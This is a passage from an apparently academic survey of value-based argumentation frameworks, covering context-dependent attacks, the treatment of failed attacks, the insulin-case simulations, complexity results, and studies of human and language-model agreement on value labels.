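| Attack | 27 degrees | 23 degrees | 19 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| O attacks K | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| K attacks O | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The occupant accepts O at 27 degrees and K at 19. At 23 degrees the arguments tie, which is reasonable because comfort favours neither.

Sadowski and Chudziak then ask when such a framework reduces to a value-based one. A reduction needs a single assignment of values to arguments, the same in every context, and one complete ranking of the values for each context. Together these must reproduce every entry of d. If arguments with the same value form a group, a reduction exists exactly when some grouping meets four conditions:

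- Unanimity: an attack within a group succeeds in every context, because no audience prefers a value to itself.
- Uniformity: if several attacks run from one group to another, they all succeed or all fail in any given context, because an audience compares the values and not the individual arguments.
- Complementarity: if attacks run in both directions between two groups, exactly one direction succeeds in each context, because one of the two values must rank higher.
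- Acyclicity: the preferences that d requires in a context never form a cycle. A successful attack on another group requires the attacker's value to rank higher, and a failed one requires the attacked argument's value to rank higher.

If the model includes only 27 and 19 degrees, the window example can be reduced. O and K go into separate groups, and exactly one attack succeeds at each temperature. This is the same solution as splitting comfort into coolness and warmth. Adding 23 degrees makes a reduction impossible. If O and K are in separate groups, complementarity fails because both attacks succeed at 23 degrees. If they are in one group, unanimity fails because K's attack on O does not succeed at 27 degrees. An audience that could rank coolness and warmth equally would solve the problem, but Sadowski and Chudziak require every audience to rank one of any two values above the other.

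Their own example has four arguments, w, x, y and z, and two contexts.

| Attack | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w attacks x | 1 | 1 |
| x attacks w | 1 | 1 |
| x attacks y | 1 | 0 |
| y attacks z | 1 | 1 |
| z attacks x | 1 | 1 |

The attacks between w and x both succeed, so by complementarity w and x must share a value. In context 1, x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x. If these arguments had different values, the required preferences would form a cycle, so x, y and z must share a value too. All four arguments therefore share one value, and attacks between arguments that share a value always succeed. But x's attack on y fails in context 2, so no reduction exists.

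Either context alone would cause no contradiction. In context 1, all four arguments can share a single value. In context 2, w and x can share a value that ranks below z's, with y's value at the top. The contradiction arises only because the arguments must keep the same values when the context changes.

The test follows the same steps as this example. It starts by giving each argument its own value and merges groups of arguments only when a condition requires it, so it doesn't have to search every possible grouping. One version took less than three minutes to process a framework with 10,000 arguments, two million attacks and 20 contexts.

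### How often a reduction exists

Sadowski and Chudziak measured the percentage of small frameworks that reduce to a value-based framework. They checked every possible framework with three arguments and up to three contexts, and sampled 200,000 at random for each other combination of argument and context numbers.

| Arguments | 1 context | 2 contexts | 3 contexts | 4 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
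| 3 | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% | under 0.002% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.003% | under 0.002% | under 0.002% |

With five arguments and two contexts, 0.003 per cent is about six frameworks out of the 200,000.

Two arguments that attack each other show why extra contexts make such a difference. With k contexts, each attack has 2ᵏ possible patterns of success and failure, so the pair has 4ᵏ combinations. The pair reduces if exactly one attack succeeds in each context (2ᵏ combinations) or if both succeed in every context (one combination). The share that reduces is (2ᵏ + 1)/4ᵏ, which is 3 in 4 with one context, 5 in 16 with two and 9 in 64 with three.

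These frameworks are uniformly random, so each ordered pair of arguments is as likely to have no attack as to have an attack with any particular pattern of success. Sadowski and Chudziak stress that this does not model real applications. A new regulation or a change of procedure may affect many related attacks in the same way, which would make the uniformity condition easier to satisfy. The percentages therefore do not estimate how many legal or medical models would reduce.

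Passing the test also doesn't show that the resulting values mean anything. The test allows any assignment of values that works, and it groups arguments without identifying what the members of a group have in common. The window example passes at 27 and 19 degrees with one value that amounts to "opening" and another that amounts to "shutting". A modeller still has to ask whether anyone cares about these values apart from the decision they were invented to explain. A failure is more informative because it rules out every assignment of values, including ones the modeller hasn't thought of.

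The valuation function δ records what a transition does to a value, while d records only which argument wins, so varying the success of an attack is not the same as reversing a value label. The same entries in d would fit both a room where opening the window improves comfort and a room where opening it changes nothing but keeping it shut makes the air worse. Someone has to work out those entries from the effects on comfort or from some other source.

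The difference matters most when an argument has no attackers. Suppose the model contains only O. At 19 degrees, δ gives opening the window a minus for comfort, so the practical reasoning scheme produces an argument against it and none for it. In the context-dependent framework, O remains and d has no attack to activate, so the occupant accepts O and opens the window in a cold room.

### Deleting or reversing a failed attack

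When an attack fails for an audience, a value-based framework deletes it, so the attacker and its target can appear in the same preferred extension. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object that an extension should be a coherent point of view, which it isn't if it contains both an argument and an objection to it. They direct this criticism at Bench-Capon's frameworks, among others. They give an example in which deletion leads a reasoner to accept both a statement and its negation.

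Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, propose reversing the failed attack instead. An expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari didn't make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert's argument is stronger. Deleting the attack would let both arguments survive, whereas reversing it preserves the conflict between them and makes the expert's argument defeat the child's.

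Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that reversal treats an outweighed objection as if it had been refuted. In the speed-camera debate, a government that ranks life above freedom installs cameras despite the objection that they intrude on privacy. The cameras do intrude on privacy, so the objection stays in the preferred extension even though the government doesn't act on it, just as Sarah accepts the argument for the car but goes on holiday. If the government later had the money to save lives without cameras, it would still have a reason to take them down.

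The two sides rely on different kinds of example. The claims that Stradivari did and didn't make the violin can't both be true, but a policy can both save lives and reduce privacy. A value-based framework wouldn't produce the result that Amgoud and Vesic criticise in the violin example, because both claims are factual and so have the same value, truth, which means the child's attack succeeds. Accepting the child's claim is a worse result, and it stands until someone adds the argument that three-year-olds can't identify the makers of violins.

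Researchers have proposed two further ways of treating a failed attack. *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences* compares all four, which differ only when the attack is one-way. In Sarah's choice between a holiday (H) and a car (C), for example, C attacks H, but she ranks relaxation above motoring.

| Treatment of the failed attack | Defeats for Sarah | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
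| Delete it | none | {H, C} |
| Reverse it | H defeats C | {H} |
| Keep it, unless the target attacks back | C defeats H | {C} |
| Keep it and add the reverse | H and C defeat each other | {H} or {C} |

Keeping the attack makes Sarah reject the holiday she prefers, and keeping both the attack and its reverse leaves her undecided. The outcome follows her ranking only if the attack is deleted or reversed. She still accepts that a new car would be nice after deletion, but not after reversal.

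Modgil and Prakken take another approach in *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*. They use attacks to decide which arguments can go together, and defeats only to decide which arguments are acceptable. Applied directly to Sarah's case, this rules out {H, C}, but neither argument defeats the other. She again has two preferred extensions, {H} and {C}, and her ranking doesn't help her choose.

Sadowski and Chudziak use both methods. They delete failed attacks when they compare contexts with rankings, because a value-based framework also deletes them, but in *Choosing the Lens* (2026) they prefer to reverse them. There they consider a team that wants approval for a change to a software service and can influence which reviews take place, such as those for performance, reliability or cost. Each argument belongs to a perspective, and its attacks fail if that perspective isn't active.

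In their abstract version, the team wants argument t accepted. Argument a comes from the same perspective as t and attacks it. Argument b attacks both t and a, a attacks b in return, and a fourth argument, g, attacks b. If all the perspectives are active, t is rejected under every ranking, because only b can defeat a, and any ranking that lets b defeat a also lets it defeat t. The team can get t accepted by keeping the perspective of a and t out of the review. The attack from a on t then fails, and g defeats b. With deletion, the preferred extension is {a, g, t}, which some audience in a value-based framework could also accept. With reversal, t defeats a, and the extension is {g, t}, which leaves out both a and b. Sadowski and Chudziak prove that no assignment of values and no ranking can lead an audience to reject both, because only b can defeat a in a value-based framework.

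They interpret the reversal as deciding an objection nobody voiced against the side that was silenced. This seems harsh, since nobody has answered argument a, and the team has only prevented the review in which someone would have raised it.

Reversal also makes it harder to tell new circumstances from a new ranking. In the fishing case after the shift in attitudes, U's attack on T fails. Deleting the failed attack leaves U in the extension, which distinguishes this case from Ghen's, where V defeats U. Reversing it makes T defeat U, so the court appears to reject the principle of restraint in both cases.

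Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, start from a result and ask whether any preferences between the arguments could have produced it. For reversal, if the result marks each argument as either accepted or rejected, such preferences exist exactly when no accepted argument attacks another and every rejected argument attacks, or is attacked by, an accepted one, so the original directions of the attacks don't matter.

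Both possible verdicts in Young's case pass this test. Someone can accept either B, S and U or A, F and T, and reject the rest. An observer who knows only the verdict therefore can't rule out a change of preference. However, Zaninotto and colleagues allow preferences between individual arguments. Preferences between values are more restricted, because S, F and T all promote economic activity and must rank together.

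### Arguing about the ranking itself

A value-based framework takes its ranking of values from outside the framework, so the parties can't use it to argue that the ranking should change. Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's theory to include arguments about preferences by letting one argument attack another argument's attack. If one argument attacks A's attack on B, and another attacks B's attack on A, the two express opposite preferences and must also attack each other.

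In Modgil and Bench-Capon's example about the weather in London, the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, so the arguments for a dry day and a wet day attack each other. Someone says that the BBC is more trustworthy, which attacks the wet-day argument's attack on the dry-day argument. Someone else says that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, which attacks the dry-day argument's attack on the wet-day argument. The claim about trust also attacks the claim about accuracy, but that attack is itself attacked by a further argument, that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. CNN's forecast therefore prevails, and someone could challenge any of the arguments that led to this result.

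Bench-Capon and Modgil use this method to justify the ranking in the animal cases. Besides the three values in the table, they have property rights and useful activity, such as hunting foxes. Four arguments restrict the ranking:

- Economic activity ranks above useful activity, because economic benefits are tangible and measurable.
- Clear law ranks above economic activity, because vague rights encourage litigation.
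- Property rights rank above clear law, because courts must apply specific legislation.
- Restraint ranks first, because judges must respect the constitutional limits on their powers.

Five values have 120 possible rankings. Each of the first three arguments excludes 60 of them, and the argument for restraint excludes 96. The only ranking left is restraint, property rights, clear law, economic activity, and then useful activity.

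Young's side could reply that people deserve the fruits of their labour as much as those of their property, so economic activity should rank above clear law. Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that property has long had specific legal protection and labour has not. A court that extended the protection would be making law, so the argument for restraint defeats the reply. Even if the reply had succeeded, restraint would still have ranked first, and U would still have defeated T. Young's side would also have to attack the argument for restraint, perhaps by saying that judges may establish new rules when old ones are out of date.

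Bench-Capon and Modgil use two American death penalty cases to illustrate how opinion about the role of judges can swing. In *Furman v Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court effectively struck down the penalty, and two justices in the majority relied on human dignity. Justice Blackmun dissented, saying that he would vote against capital punishment as a legislator but that it would be improper to do so as a judge. After its membership changed, the court effectively reinstated the penalty in *Gregg v Georgia* (1976).

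An extended framework can also represent a change of circumstances. "It is 27 degrees" can attack K's attack on O, and "it is 19 degrees" can attack O's attack on K. The occupant then gets the right answer at both temperatures, although O and K share a value and her ranking never changes. The two claims must attack each other because one favours O and the other favours K, and this is correct here because the room can't be at both temperatures.

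The same requirement is a problem when both circumstances can hold at once. "The patient has a clot" favours giving the blood-thinning drug, and "the patient is bleeding" favours withholding it. In an extended framework these claims must attack each other, even though both can be true. *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences* raises this objection with a murder suspect who has both a motive and an alibi. The modeller needs an extra argument for the combination to represent this suspect in an extended framework.

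The paper's alternative is to give each set of accepted arguments its own preferences, and to require an extension to be acceptable under its own preferences. A modeller could prefer the argument for the drug when the accepted facts include only a clot, prefer the argument against it when they include only bleeding, and decide separately what to prefer when they include both. Because the preferences apply directly to arguments, the modeller can also prefer O to K in a hot room, which no ranking of values allows. But the modeller has to supply this preference directly rather than derive it from a value, so the model no longer explains why a hot room is a reason to open the window.

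## Checking the model in circumstances its designer did not foresee

### Running the insulin case on a computer

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of the insulin case contains a mistake. In the model, anyone who has money and no insulin can buy some, so if Hal has money, he can buy insulin from the chemist instead of taking Carla's, although the problem rules this out. Atkinson and Bench-Capon left the purchase out of the thirteen arguments they wrote by hand, but a program that generates every argument the model allows will include it.

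Alison Chorley and colleagues ran into such spurious arguments when they built a simulation of the case. They made three changes to the states:

- A yes-or-no variable records whether the chemist is open, so that Hal can't simply replace the insulin he lost.
- Life has three levels: good health, critical and dead. With only two, Carla could die after Hal had compensated her but before she could buy insulin.
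- Money has three levels: more than enough, enough to buy insulin, and not enough. With only two, compensating Carla had no effect if she already had money.

The simulation then confirmed the results that Atkinson and Bench-Capon had worked out by hand. It also showed a delay they had not described. When Hal and Carla both had money, neither acted until Carla's health became critical, because she was waiting for Hal to pay and he didn't want to. She then bought insulin herself, and Hal compensated her only if he was noble or sacrificial. Hal and Carla knew each other's finances in the simulation, so it did not test what Hal should do when he doesn't know whether Carla has money.

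A second simulation added the government as a third agent. It could give insulin to anyone who had none, and fine anyone who took insulin without compensating the owner, provided that he could pay. Its values were its citizens' lives, its own money and its citizens' money. These are the results when Hal and Carla are both selfish:

| Government's ranking | Neither has money | Only Hal has money | Only Carla has money | Both have money |
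|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives > own money > citizens' money | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin | gives insulin | fines Hal, gives insulin |
| lives > citizens' money > own money | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin | gives insulin |
| own money > lives > citizens' money | does nothing | fines Hal | Carla buys insulin | fines Hal, Carla buys insulin |

Carla never buys insulin if she expects to get it free. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with prescription charges in Britain, which the government introduced because people who could afford their medicines were not paying for them. Hal also stops compensating Carla, unless he is noble or sacrificial, because her life is no longer in danger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that government intervention prevents deaths but removes the need for unselfishness. The last row contradicts the claim about deaths, since a government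 that puts its own money first gives a penniless Carla nothing.

One suggestion for making Hal compensate Carla is to increase the fine, but this would work only if he has more than enough money. Another is for the modeller to add a value for the stigma of being fined. If Hal cares enough about avoiding this stigma, he will compensate Carla even if he is selfish.

### Four ways a model can fail in a new setting

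The chemist's opening hours are an example of a missing proposition. The original model had one state for two situations, one in which Hal could buy insulin and one in which he couldn't. A person could expose this by asking critical question 13, whether the action is possible, but the objection can't be derived from the model because its preconditions list buying as possible. In other cases, the merged situations need different value labels. The relevant question is then question 4, whether the goal would promote the value, but δ assigns both situations the same label.

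A modeller can also apply a promotion rule in circumstances it does not suit. The rule that comfort depends on the distance from 21 degrees may be right for the occupant at her desk but wrong for her in bed, where she might prefer 17. Cooling the bedroom from 23 degrees to 19 would then promote her comfort, but the rule gives =. Question 4 could reveal this too, but the question can arise in the model only if the model contains a competing rule. Restricting the rule to waking hours would not solve the problem, because the label is also = by default when no rule applies. A fourth label, "unknown", would show which cases the rules do not cover.

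The stigma of being fined is a value missing from the model. Questions 9 and 10 concern whether an action affects another value, but they can be applied only to values the model already lists. The contractualist framework has the same limitation, since somebody has to supply its values.

Finally, a word can change meaning between settings. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes a disclosure by its sender, subject, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). The paper varies whether the setting calls for the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it, and counts sharing as appropriate only if both are true. If a modeller writes the rule "disclosing a home address demotes privacy" for a social network and reuses it for an ambulance service, the rule will produce an objection to telling the crew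 where the patient lives.

If the two services mean the same thing by privacy, the modeller can solve the problem by adding the recipient's role to the states. But one might mean secrecy and the other appropriate sharing, in which case the modeller needs two values. Asking people why they disagree with a label can show which change is right.

| Failure | Critical question that could reveal it | Can the model raise it by itself? |
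|---|---|---|
| Missing proposition | 13 (is the action possible?), 2 (where does it lead?) or 4 (does it promote the value?) | no, because the two situations are one state |
| Rule outside its range | 4 | only if it contains a competing rule |
| Absent value | 9 or 10 (does it affect another value?) | no |
| Change of meaning | 4 | only if each meaning has its own name |

Comparing several people's models can help. Carla's model might include the chemist's opening hours even if Hal's doesn't, and she could then object to his proposal. But if one designer wrote both models, they will probably have the same gaps.

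### The cost of completeness

Adding more propositions and values makes the model grow quickly. With 36 states and four values, δ has 36 × 36 × 4 = 5,184 possible entries. One more yes-or-no variable doubles the states to 72 and quadruples the entries to 20,736. The simulation's three changes enlarge the model far more. Assuming that anyone who has insulin is alive, each person has 15 possible combinations of insulin, money and health. With the chemist open or closed, there are 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 states and 810,000 possible entries.

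Most of these entries never matter. The published table for the original scenario lists only 24 transitions, which need 96 labels. Promotion rules can generate these labels, but someone still has to check them.

Adding values makes it harder to find out whether some audience, or every audience, accepts an argument. The simplest method is to try every complete ranking of the values. The insulin case has four values and therefore 24 rankings, only six of which put each person's life above that person's freedom. Ten values have 3.6 million rankings, and fifteen have 1.3 trillion.

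Bench-Capon and colleagues proved that the problem is hard by translating a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a value-based framework. In 3-SAT, one has to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a statement such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The translation has three steps:

1. Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments in which two values alternate. The two arguments with the preferred value survive, so ranking the values is equivalent to making the variable true or false.
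2. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a target argument.
3. If a variable's setting would make a clause true, an argument from that variable's ring attacks the clause.

Some audience accepts the target exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. A fast method for finding such an audience would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

Some frameworks are easier to check than others. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) classify frameworks by how many arguments share a value and by the shape of the network. They use treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. When the treewidth is small, an algorithm can solve the problem piece by piece.

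| Type of framework | Does some audience, or every audience, accept an argument? |
|---|---|
| Each argument has its own value | trivial |
| At most two arguments share a value, and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either | polynomial time |
| Bounded treewidth when arguments are linked by an attack or a shared value | linear time |
| Bounded number of arguments per value, and bounded treewidth in the network of attacks between values | linear time |
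| At most two arguments share a value, with one attack between arguments of the same value | hard |
| Up to three arguments share a value, even if the attacks form a tree | hard |

These results favour models that use each value only a few times. Dividing comfort and privacy into narrower values may therefore make a framework easier to compute, even though it increases the number of possible value rankings.

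It is much easier to take the full set of arguments that someone accepts and find a ranking of values that would produce exactly that set, or show that there is none. Bench-Capon and colleagues give a procedure for this whose running time grows with the square of the number of arguments. A modeller can use it to check the model against a person's judgements. If no ranking produces the set that she accepts, the model's arguments, attacks or assignment of values must be wrong for her.

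The procedure in their 2005 technical report needs a correction. Suppose x and z₂ promote one value, y and z₁ promote another, x attacks z₁, and y attacks z₂. No complete ranking of the values makes {x, y} exactly the set of accepted arguments, because one of the two attacks always fails. The procedure still reports success because it checks that each attack could succeed but doesn't record the preference each one requires. Building the ranking from the top down, one value at a time, avoids the mistake and is still fast.

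### How well people agree about value labels

Language models might supply δ's labels without anyone having to write them all beforehand. In one *MoVa* (2025) prompt, the model labels each of ten values according to whether someone who holds the value would choose an action because of it, refuse the action because of it, or find the value irrelevant. These three options resemble δ's +, − and =, although the prompt doesn't describe the states before and after the action.

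Several recent studies have tested whether people agree on similar questions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had two people decide whether each value was present in texts written by a language model, and what stance each text took towards it. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) had people rate whether the value labels on online posts about personal conflicts were reasonable and whether their direction was right. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model name the values behind each option in a dilemma, then asked people how strongly each value supported or opposed the option.

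In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), people chose the main value in a described situation from a list of ten. In *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026), people rated whether actions correctly expressed or suppressed a stated value. In *VIAS* (2026), two employees of mid-sized and large organisations judged whether a value was relevant to the decision in a workplace scenario.

Some of the studies report kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit when people's ratings on a scale are close but not identical.

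| Study | Items | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | 240 | kappa 0.81 |
| *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* | 290 | weighted kappa about 0.70 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 150 | weighted kappa 0.61 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | 1,000 | 62.4%, kappa 0.58 |
| Chen and Shen | 54 | on 89% of items, at least two people took the same stance |
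| *VIAS* | 20 | 75% |

The last two figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. If three people rated each of Chen and Shen's items, at least two would take the same stance 78 per cent of the time even if they all answered at random. In *VIAS*, one person said yes to 17 scenarios and the other to 16. At those rates they would agree on 71 per cent of scenarios by chance, which is only slightly below the 75 per cent they actually agreed on.

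Many of the studies also asked people to check a proposed label, which is easier than producing one. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* instead asked people to choose a value themselves. 78.1 per cent of the time, they chose the label that two language models had agreed on. The two people who judged each situation agreed with each other less often: both chose the models' label in 61.1 per cent of cases, and both chose the same alternative in only 1.3 per cent, so there is little sign of a shared human view that the models missed.

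Larger collections of labels exist, but researchers don't always keep the sign. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes one in which annotators marked each value in a sentence as attained or constrained, roughly a plus or a minus. Both that study and *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) merge the two marks into "present". A model trained on the merged data could learn that a sentence concerns privacy without learning whether privacy gains or loses.

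### Where language models go wrong

Overall accuracy can hide errors that mostly go one way. *CI-Work* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether an AI agent had used sensitive information. The model matched the majority of three people in 88 per cent of cases, but in 38 of its 43 errors it missed a use that the people had seen. If a model that labelled transitions had the same bias, it would record minuses as equals signs, and the objections based on those minuses would be lost.

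Giving a model more context doesn't always improve its value labels. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) compared labels for political sentences with and without the rest of the document. Among the sentences whose labels changed when the model saw the whole document, 25 per cent became exactly correct and 18 per cent stopped being correct. With retrieved background knowledge, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent. In one example, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The correct label was conformity to rules, but with the background material the model added societal security, apparently because of the topic.

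Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed one feature of a moral dilemma at a time, for example by replacing a stranger with a family member. They tested 22 language models and compared them with 132 people on 20 scenarios. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its changes of judgment correlated only moderately with theirs, at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35 per cent, yet its changes correlated more closely with people's for two of the three kinds of variation. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to test a model only in its original setting. The study measured choices, so it can't show whether a new circumstance changed the value labels or the ranking.

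### Supplying labels at run time

*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) already uses a language model to make a similar judgment while a system is running. Before one AI agent passes information to another, the model assesses whether the disclosure is appropriate, given what the information is, whom it is about, the two agents' roles and the terms on which it is shared. The assessment also depends on what information the recipient already has, because two facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive together. δ could represent this dependence only if the states recorded the earlier disclosures.

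A value-based framework could use a language model in the same way, labelling a transition only when it has to be considered. The insulin scenario would then need at most 96 labels, and these could reflect circumstances that the formal states omit. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the functions that give values their meaning a grounding function, and agents build their own value systems on top of it. A language model could serve as the grounding function for people who mean the same thing by their values. Mary and Jane would each need a separate grounding function, because they disagree about what promotes happiness.

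The framework should still make the final choice. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models that read both text and images on choices for a household robot. Turning off a light, for example, might save energy or help a baby to sleep. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual choice, the models picked a correct action only 13 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. Even when they correctly recognised which value an action served, they scored only 16 to 29 per cent. Training one model on the task raised its score on these conflicts from 18 to 78 per cent, but a value-based framework can apply the audience's ranking of values without training.

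To get their labels, Han and colleagues had language models write reactions for the people affected and then extracted values from those reactions. An automated check of the labels matched the judgments of two of the researchers with an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels fit the invented reactions, but real residents might react differently.

Run-time labels therefore need checks of their own. A program can calculate the decision under each of the three possible labels and ask a person only if the decisions differ. If the occupant ranks quiet above comfort and the street is noisy, she should keep the window shut whatever the label for comfort, so an error in that label would not change the decision. When the label does affect the decision, the language model's output can include the difference between the two states on which it based the label, so that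 someone can challenge that reason with critical question 4. People affected by the decisions should also review a sample of the labels, including those marked =, and count missed harms separately from false alarms.

None of these checks will reveal a value that nobody asks about. Language models can suggest some of these missing values. The model used by Chiu and colleagues, for example, proposed values freely before sorting them into 16 classes. Somebody still has to decide whether to add a suggested value to the framework.

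### A test procedure

A modeller can test labels from any source by changing one circumstance at a time:

1. Choose a transition whose label people accept, and list the circumstances around it, including those that the states omit.
2. Change one circumstance and write down the label that the model predicts.
3. Ask the people affected, separately and without showing them the prediction, whether the action would now make things better, worse or no different for that value, and why. Ask whether it would affect anything else they care about.
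4. Repeat some questions later to see how consistent the answers are.
5. Compare the answers with the prediction, and use people's reasons to find the fault.

In this constructed example, the occupant is at her desk in a room at 23 degrees. It is mild outside and the street is quiet. The model predicts that opening the window will cool the room to 19 degrees and leave her comfort unchanged.

| Change | Model's label for comfort | Occupant's answer | Repair |
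|---|---|---|---|
| None | = | no different | none |
| She is in bed, where she prefers 17 degrees | = | better | add a rule for the night |
| It is 35 degrees outside, so the room warms to 27 | = | worse | add the outdoor temperature to the states |
| Workmen are digging up the street | = | no different, but too noisy | add quiet as a value |

A single mismatch between the model's answer and a person's is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), participants saw five scenarios twice, with the options in a different order, and made the same choice only 69.4 per cent of the time. If several people consistently give the same answer and the model gives another, the modeller should change the model. If each person is consistent but they disagree with each other, they may need separate labels.

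With ten yes-or-no circumstances, this procedure needs 11 cases, including the original, whereas testing every combination would need 1,024. But changing one circumstance at a time can't show how two of them interact. A rule for the blood-thinning drug could give the right label for a patient with a clot and for a patient who is bleeding, but the wrong label for a patient with both. Testing every pair of changes adds another 45 cases. If that is too many, the modeller can start with pairs of changes that have opposite effects on the same value.
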